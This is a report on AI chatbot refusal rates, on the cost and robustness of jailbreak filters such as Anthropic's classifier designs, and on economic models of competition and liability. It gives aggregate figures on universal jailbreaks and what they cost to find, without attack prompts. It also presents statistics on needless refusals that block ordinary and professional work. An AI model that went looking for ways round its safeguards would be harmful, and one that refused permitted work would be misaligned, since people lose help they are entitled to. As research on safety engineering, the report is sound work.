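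The Board cannot say what caused the gap but lists training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Some models cited local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, which Gemini 3 Pro gave as its reason for declining to produce a flyer about the king. But a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of what caused its refusal, and law alone doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Claude may be reacting to how contentious a subject is, regardless of local law.

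The Board also asked the models to justify violence against leaders or institutions, or to write a limerick depicting or endorsing it. They refused 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. If any of the ten models had always complied, the average could not have exceeded 90%. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused to criticize a government, must therefore have refused at least some of the violent requests.

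### Direction by subject

Biology and cybersecurity lack a survey of this kind, so the evidence there comes mostly from individual firms. A strict filter can affect some subjects much more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields, and nearly 40% on the science test GPQA Diamond.

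| Subject | Refusals from 2024 to 2026 | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Fell at several large Western firms, unevenly; still common for criticism of repressive governments | The think tank's two surveys, AI Watchman, Meta's figures, the Oversight Board | SpeechMap still finds wide gaps between firms |
| Sexual content | Very rare when users discuss books; OpenAI loosened its rules on writing in 2025 but shelved its adult mode; xAI tightened image editing in 2026 | Yu and colleagues; the firms' announcements | None of the surveys repeats requests for explicit writing |
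| Violence | High for endorsing attacks; ChatGPT's limits tightened in October 2026 | The Oversight Board; OpenAI's announcement | No comparable figure for 2024 |
| Biology | Rose sharply with Fable 5 in June 2026, then partly fell in August | Benchmark results; Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks | One firm's public model |
| Cybersecurity | Rose with Fable 5, then eased in September; fell for customers whom OpenAI had approved | Anthropic's published rules; OpenAI's tests | The firms' own figures |

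Refusal rates therefore show no general decline across the market. They fell mainly on lawful speech, where a wrong answer is embarrassing or offensive. They rose or stayed high on subjects where an answer could help someone cause physical harm or break into computers. Verified access makes the cybersecurity row harder to interpret, because an average over all customers would mix a stricter public product with a much looser one for approved defenders.

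### Competition, correction or politics

Refusal rates still differ very widely between firms, whereas a race to the bottom would narrow the gaps as rivals copied the most permissive firm. OpenAI's models grew more reluctant on political prompts while xAI was advertising answers to "spicy" questions. Mistral is also unlikely to have been copying xAI, because SpeechMap found minimal censorship in Mistral's models from its earliest releases.

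xAI itself provides the clearest case of outside measurement lowering refusals. Its Grok 4 Fast model scored about 78% on SpeechMap, although xAI's models usually score above 90%. After SpeechMap published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest. The company had changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that it adds to every conversation, and the scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. xAI could loosen the model this way without retraining it. But the company was restoring its own usual level, and there is no sign that it was reacting to lost customers. A ranking probably matters most to a firm that sells itself on being at the top of it.

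The data best fit the explanation that firms are correcting needless refusals. If so, refusals of harmless requests should fall most at strict firms, which have the most mistakes to fix, while refusals of harmful requests should stay the same. The think tank saw notable improvement at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude was among the models that discussed challenged books without hesitation. In the Oversight Board's tests, models that wrote satire about leaders still mostly declined to endorse violence against them. Anthropic's August revision of its biology filter was also mostly a correction.

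Correction has not been steady, though, as OpenAI's earlier increase and Grok 4.20's split scores show. Not every part of a firm's system improved, either. In AI Watchman's tests, the moderation endpoint kept flagging harmless Wikipedia pages, with 81.5% of its flags for violence. One flagged biographical passage described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Competition could still be why firms fix mistaken refusals, since users dislike being refused. The data are evidence against a race in which firms copy a laxer rival on dangerous requests, but they can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have corrected its models more slowly without competitors.

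Political pressure should change refusal rates suddenly, around political events and on contested subjects, and it could raise them as well as lower them. OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025 and Meta released Llama 4 in April, both soon after the change of administration in Washington. In July, as Dai and colleagues note, the administration announced that federal agencies would buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". But the think tank had criticized chatbots for excessive refusals a year before the administration changed. Anthropic's models also still score poorly on SpeechMap, so the administration's preferences have not swayed every American firm.

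The timing of the unannounced increases in refusals in 2025 is consistent with political pressure. GPT-4.1 became stricter on Israel amid news of ceasefire talks over Gaza, and both OpenAI models became stricter on abortion in the same weeks that Texas passed a bill against abortion medication. Dai and colleagues stress that they can only speculate about the cause. A company-wide decision on Israel would probably have made GPT-5 stricter on the topic too, but it did not become stricter. GPT-5 also described the newly refused abortion pages as containing dangerous procedural details and dosages, so a change to its medical safeguards could also explain those refusals.

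The three explanations are hardest to separate for political speech, because a needless refusal there is at once a mistake, a reason to try a rival and a political grievance. SpeechMap's public data could help, because a single judge has now scored its answers from all 269 models and a researcher could plot the scores by release date. A sudden rise in complete answers at American firms in early 2025, but not at the French firm Mistral, would point to politics. If each firm's scores instead rose soon after a more permissive rival released a strong model, competition would be the better explanation.

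## How much robustness one firm can afford

Stronger protection against jailbreaks takes more computing and staff time, delays releases, and produces false positives. Rivals have little effect on what a filter costs to run, but a product that arrives late or blocks harmless work gives customers a reason to try a rival's.

### What Anthropic's filters cost

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the filters Anthropic uses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and paying users, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

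A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

- an older pair of filters, one reading the request and the other reading the answer on its own;
- a single filter that reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing;
- a two-stage version, in which a small filter reads everything and passes about 10% of it to a larger one;
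- a cheaper two-stage version that starts with a probe, like the one that later screened Fable 5's traffic, and passes about 5.5% to a separate filter.

Two stages save money because the early stage passes a conversation on instead of blocking it, so it can be cheap and overcautious, and only the later stage has to be accurate. A probe costs even less to run because it reuses calculations the model has already made. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

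Paid testers then attacked each design. In the table, a serious bypass is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
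| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model, assuming the older pair added about 23%, as the 2025 version did.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from something other than the newer designs, such as a different cutoff or different traffic. The newest design also refused slightly more than the version with two filters.

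The gain in robustness is uncertain because the testers found so few bypasses. If the newest design were no harder to break than the older pair, they would find about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

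An attacker who bypasses a model's filters may still end up with a weaker model. Two attacks that worked against the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on the science test GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

The staff cost is harder to estimate. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest design. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the testing would cost about $350,000, a small sum for a company that raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. Skilled engineers are probably harder to find than money, and working on filters takes them away from the product.

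A firm can partly avoid delaying a launch by accepting more false positives, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 early with broad filters. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic had by then introduced its cheaper and more reliable filtering system. Even so, the company expected Fable 5's filters to trigger in up to 5% of sessions, about a hundred times the 0.05% of queries in the 2026 tests. Queries and sessions are different units, but most of the gap arises because the earlier filters looked for a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable 5's covered much broader subjects. How many customers a firm loses therefore depends heavily on how much harmless work it has to screen along with the dangerous kind.

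### What the spending buys

AISI has also timed its experts' attacks on recent models from different firms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies says the attacks took about 30 minutes on one firm's latest model and about five hours on another's.

A model can also be robust on one subject and weak on others. In one case, AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A firm can therefore limit its false positives by protecting only the subjects where misuse would be worst, but everything else then stays easy to unlock. Even within a protected subject, AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

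FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured robustness in dollars. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

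| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit because FAR.AI stopped without finding anything. It also covers only known techniques, and AISI's specialists, who look for new ones, had partly bypassed Fable 5's cyber filter in June. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cheapest subject for Grok cost $24.

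Lack of money can't explain these gaps. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and FAR.AI says existing engineering could prevent the weaknesses it found. The results also don't suggest that robustness ruins a business, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell far more to companies than xAI does. But those two firms may be able to be strict because their products are popular, so the comparison doesn't show that robustness helps sales.

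Because open models catch up, even a very robust firm can only delay attackers, for a period AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber work, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. As that gap shrinks, the same filter delays attackers for less time but still blocks as many honest customers.

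### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a month, and a block lowers the chance that the user continues by 10 percentage points. That is within the range of 3 to 17 points that Kireyev's chat-log study found where refusals clearly drove users away. The other numbers here are invented, and the result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real firm. The number of lost continuations is

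conversations × share flagged × drop in continuation.

If the filter flags 0.05% of conversations, the provider loses 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.10 = 50 continuations. At 1% it loses 1,000, and at 5% it loses 5,000.

A lost continuation costs the provider money only if the user takes their business elsewhere. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 customers, with 20 each. Of these customers, 2,500 are professionals, such as biologists and security analysts, who pay $200 a month, and the rest pay $20. The professionals are 5% of the customers but bring in about a third of the $1.45 million in monthly revenue.

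The cost of the blocks then depends on how easily customers can switch and on who gets blocked. If an equally good rival is one click away, perhaps 20% of the users who break off never return, so each block has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of losing the customer. If an employer has built its work around the product, perhaps only 1% never return, and the chance falls to 0.1%. Blocks might fall evenly on everyone, or nine in ten might fall on the professionals, whose work is closest to the dangerous subjects.

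| Share flagged | Continuations lost | Revenue lost: easy switching, blocks spread evenly | Revenue lost: easy switching, blocks mostly on professionals | Revenue lost: hard switching, blocks mostly on professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 0.02% | 0.13% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.0% | 10.7% | 0.62% |

At 0.05%, the provider loses very little in any of these cases. At 5%, the loss ranges from under 1% of revenue to more than 10%. Easy switching has the largest effect, multiplying the loss by about 17, while concentrating the blocks on professionals multiplies it by about five.

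The worst case probably underestimates how many customers would leave. With 5% flagged and most blocks on professionals, the filter stops each professional in 18 of 20 conversations, much as Fable 5's filters did to some biologists at launch. These professionals soon learn that the product can't do the job, so their chance of leaving is likely to be well above 2% per block. A fallback model makes them less likely to leave, because a blocked customer still gets an answer. The calculation also leaves out new customers who never sign up because of a strict reputation, and buyers who choose a provider because it is strict.

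Filters also add computing costs. If running the model takes half of this provider's revenue, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 filters would cost about 12% of revenue, more than the worst-case loss in the table. An overhead below 1% would cost about 0.4%. Better engineering has made filters cheap to run, so false positives are now the cost most likely to limit a firm.

### What economic models predict

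Economists have modelled how competition affects AI safety, but mostly without refusals in mind. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closest, because the firms in his model choose how tightly to restrict their products. A looser product is stronger in the market but more likely to cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Each firm's expected payoff is

U = [1 − F(x_max)] × s × π − F(x_max).

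Here x is a firm's looseness and x_max is the looseness of the least restricted product. F(x_max) is the chance of a catastrophe, and π is the value of winning the market on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The firm's chance of winning, s, is its x^α divided by the sum of every firm's x^α. The exponent α measures how much looseness helps a firm win.

A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival can loosen a little and raise its chance of winning without changing the chance of a catastrophe, because the rival is still the loosest. It therefore keeps loosening until it matches the rival. In equilibrium every firm is equally loose, and the firm that values winning most determines which levels of looseness can last. When α is high, firms may drop nearly all restrictions even if the prize is tiny compared with the harm.

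A stricter firm's chance of winning depends heavily on α. If one of two rivals is 20% looser than the other, the stricter firm has a 45% chance of winning when α is 1 and a 29% chance when α is 5.

Polborn's prediction that all firms end up alike does not fit the hundredfold gap that FAR.AI found. Several of his assumptions would have to change before the model described refusals:

- Only the loosest product affects the danger, which holds only if every attacker can find and use it.
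- Each firm sets one level of restriction, whereas real firms set different levels for different subjects and customers.
- A firm can become safer only by restricting its product more. A better filter can stop more attackers while blocking fewer customers.
- A catastrophe hurts every firm equally. In practice, courts and newspapers may single out the firm whose model the attacker used.

In a later model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn, summarized by UChicago Harris (2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The more firms take part, the larger the share each one spends on speed. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the outcome to be bad on average, because a catastrophe would hit it whether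 or not it took part.

Polborn's two models lead to different conclusions about whether more rivals make things worse. In his 2025 model, when the prize is small relative to the harm, the danger is greatest with two competitors, because with more competitors a little extra looseness is less likely to decide who wins. In the joint model, each new entrant pushes the others toward speed. Firms face different decisions in the two models, so neither gives a simple rule for how many AI providers a country should want.

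The joint model covers the staff and computing that a firm takes from its safety budget, but not the customers who leave after a false positive. Applying it to refusals would mean adding them, because a firm can lose customers this way even if its filter is free. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Refusal policies may be hard to use as such a commitment, because rivals can't easily check how robust a firm's filters are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar problem in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden abilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

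*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) addresses delay most directly. It considers two firms that each decide whether to release a model now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Either model may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be. A firm that releases an unsafe model pays for only part of the harm and can withdraw the model afterwards. A firm that releases alone gains a larger share of the market, for example because it collects user data or because customers find it hard to switch.

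Competition can lead firms to release models too early or too late. Both firms may release too early because each fears being second, and this is more likely when being first is worth a lot and the two technologies are alike. Or a firm may wait for its rival to discover the dangers, so the public gets a useful product later than it should. As the chance that a model is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too hastily to releasing too little, and finally to a point where neither would release early even if they cooperated.

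Firms in this model can only release or wait, but Anthropic took a middle course with Fable 5 by releasing early and refusing many requests. To capture this, the model would have to let firms choose a refusal threshold at release, with stricter thresholds losing more customers. Switching costs would then help an early, strict firm keep the customers it annoyed, but would also increase the disadvantage of arriving late with a better filter.

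*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model for one field, such as healthcare. The developer invests in safety and performance first, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. The developer knows the specialist must meet the minimum, so it does less itself and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. This happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level of safety the two firms would have reached without regulation, and it doesn't happen when the rule covers only the developer. Suitable rules for both firms can raise safety and each firm's profits, because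 each can count on the other to do its part.

The paper treats safety as a single quantity, which could include filters. Its setup fits a companion app built on a mainstream AI model well, and a mild rule on such apps might lead the provider to leave more of the filtering to them. The app's maker can add a filter, but it may be a poor substitute for the provider's, because the maker can't use a probe to read a closed model's internal activity. The paper's model has only one general-purpose developer. It would need competing developers and customers who dislike filters to predict whether a permissive provider would take business from a strict one.

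### When permissive rivals limit a firm

Permissive rivals limit a firm's robustness most when several conditions hold together:

- The rival's model is about as good at the blocked work.
- Customers know this and can switch cheaply.
- The blocks fall on customers who bring in a lot of revenue.
- Harmless and dangerous requests look alike to the filter.
- The firm pays little of the cost when an attacker succeeds.

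Cyber defense comes close to meeting all of these conditions. After commercial filters blocked its investigation, Hugging Face found an open model good enough to finish the work. Casual users of Fable 5 met few of the conditions, since they rarely triggered the filters and had no equally capable alternative. The limit can therefore be tight for one subject and loose for another at the same firm. Four developments can loosen it.

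Better filters help when harmful and harmless requests differ. In Anthropic's tests, the single filter that read the request and the answer together had about half the rate of serious bypasses and about half the refusals of the older pair of filters. A filter can't reduce both at once when an attacker and an honest professional send the same text.

**Verified access** handles some of those cases by exempting the highest-paying customers from the filter. In the illustrative calculation, identity checks that exempt nine in ten professionals reduce the loss from 10.7% of revenue to about 1.2%, assuming customers can switch providers easily and the filter flagged 5% of conversations before the exemption.

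**Legal liability** makes weak safeguards expensive. A firm that pays nothing for the harm its model causes has too little reason to be careful, but Choi and colleagues show that making it pay for all the harm isn't always right either. For a firm without rivals, they find that private and public interests match when

(harm that others bear) / (harm the firm pays for) = (benefit to customers) / (the firm's profit).

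Suppose a safe model earns its maker $1 billion and gives customers $3 billion in benefits beyond what they pay. The firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should be liable for a quarter of the harm. If it were liable for all the harm, it would hold back models that are worth releasing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that well-designed liability can deter unsafe release even when the worst outcome is human extinction, because smaller disasters would have the same cause.

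Liability doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may also be needed. Liability is also harder to apply to refusals, because a court would have to trace an attack to one provider's answer when the attacker might have used several models. And it doesn't protect the strict firm from a rival beyond the court's reach, such as a hobbyist who publishes an altered open-weight model.

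**Common rules** remove the advantage a rival gains by being lax, which Bueno de Mesquita argues is why firms may ask for regulation. The rules have to stay fixed to have this effect. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale's baseline shifts as other models improve, as does the baseline in Anthropic's July rule on software flaws, so the scale would loosen over time if it became a legal minimum.

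FAR.AI's proposed minimum is a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of them publicly documented and already stopped by other developers. The standard wouldn't fall if a rival were laxer, and it could rise as researchers publish more attacks. It is also known to be affordable, because competitors already meet it. But a firm could meet it and still ignore the newest attacks, which are the ones that AISI's experts use.

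### The case for sharing safety work

Firms may also lower the cost of robustness by sharing what they learn. If ChatGPT fails at a customer's task, Anthropic can win the customer by showing that Claude does it better. But if ChatGPT causes serious harm, the customer may give up on AI altogether, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that Claude is safer because such failures are rare. A firm can therefore gain from helping its rivals avoid disasters, even while it keeps its other research secret. The same reasoning implies that each firm will spend too little on safety, since much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

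The argument is weaker for refusals than for rare accidents. Customers can see at once which chatbot answers a harmless question and which declines it, so accurate refusal is a selling point. A firm might share its knowledge of new jailbreaks but keep secret its methods for reducing false positives. Anthropic has gone further by publishing the design and refusal rates of its cheaper filters, though not their training data.

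Public rankings also give buyers some evidence of which firm is safer. A buyer can see that one model's safeguards were broken for $58, while another's held past $14,000. A robust firm can advertise that difference and earn a commercial return on its spending, but this gives it less reason to help lower-ranked firms.

Sharing also has a technical drawback. If many firms adopted the same design and training data, a new attack on one might work on all of them, and an attacker would no longer need to look for the weakest provider. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a light filter to decide which conversations need a closer look, though its filter looks for sensitive topics rather than jailbreaks.
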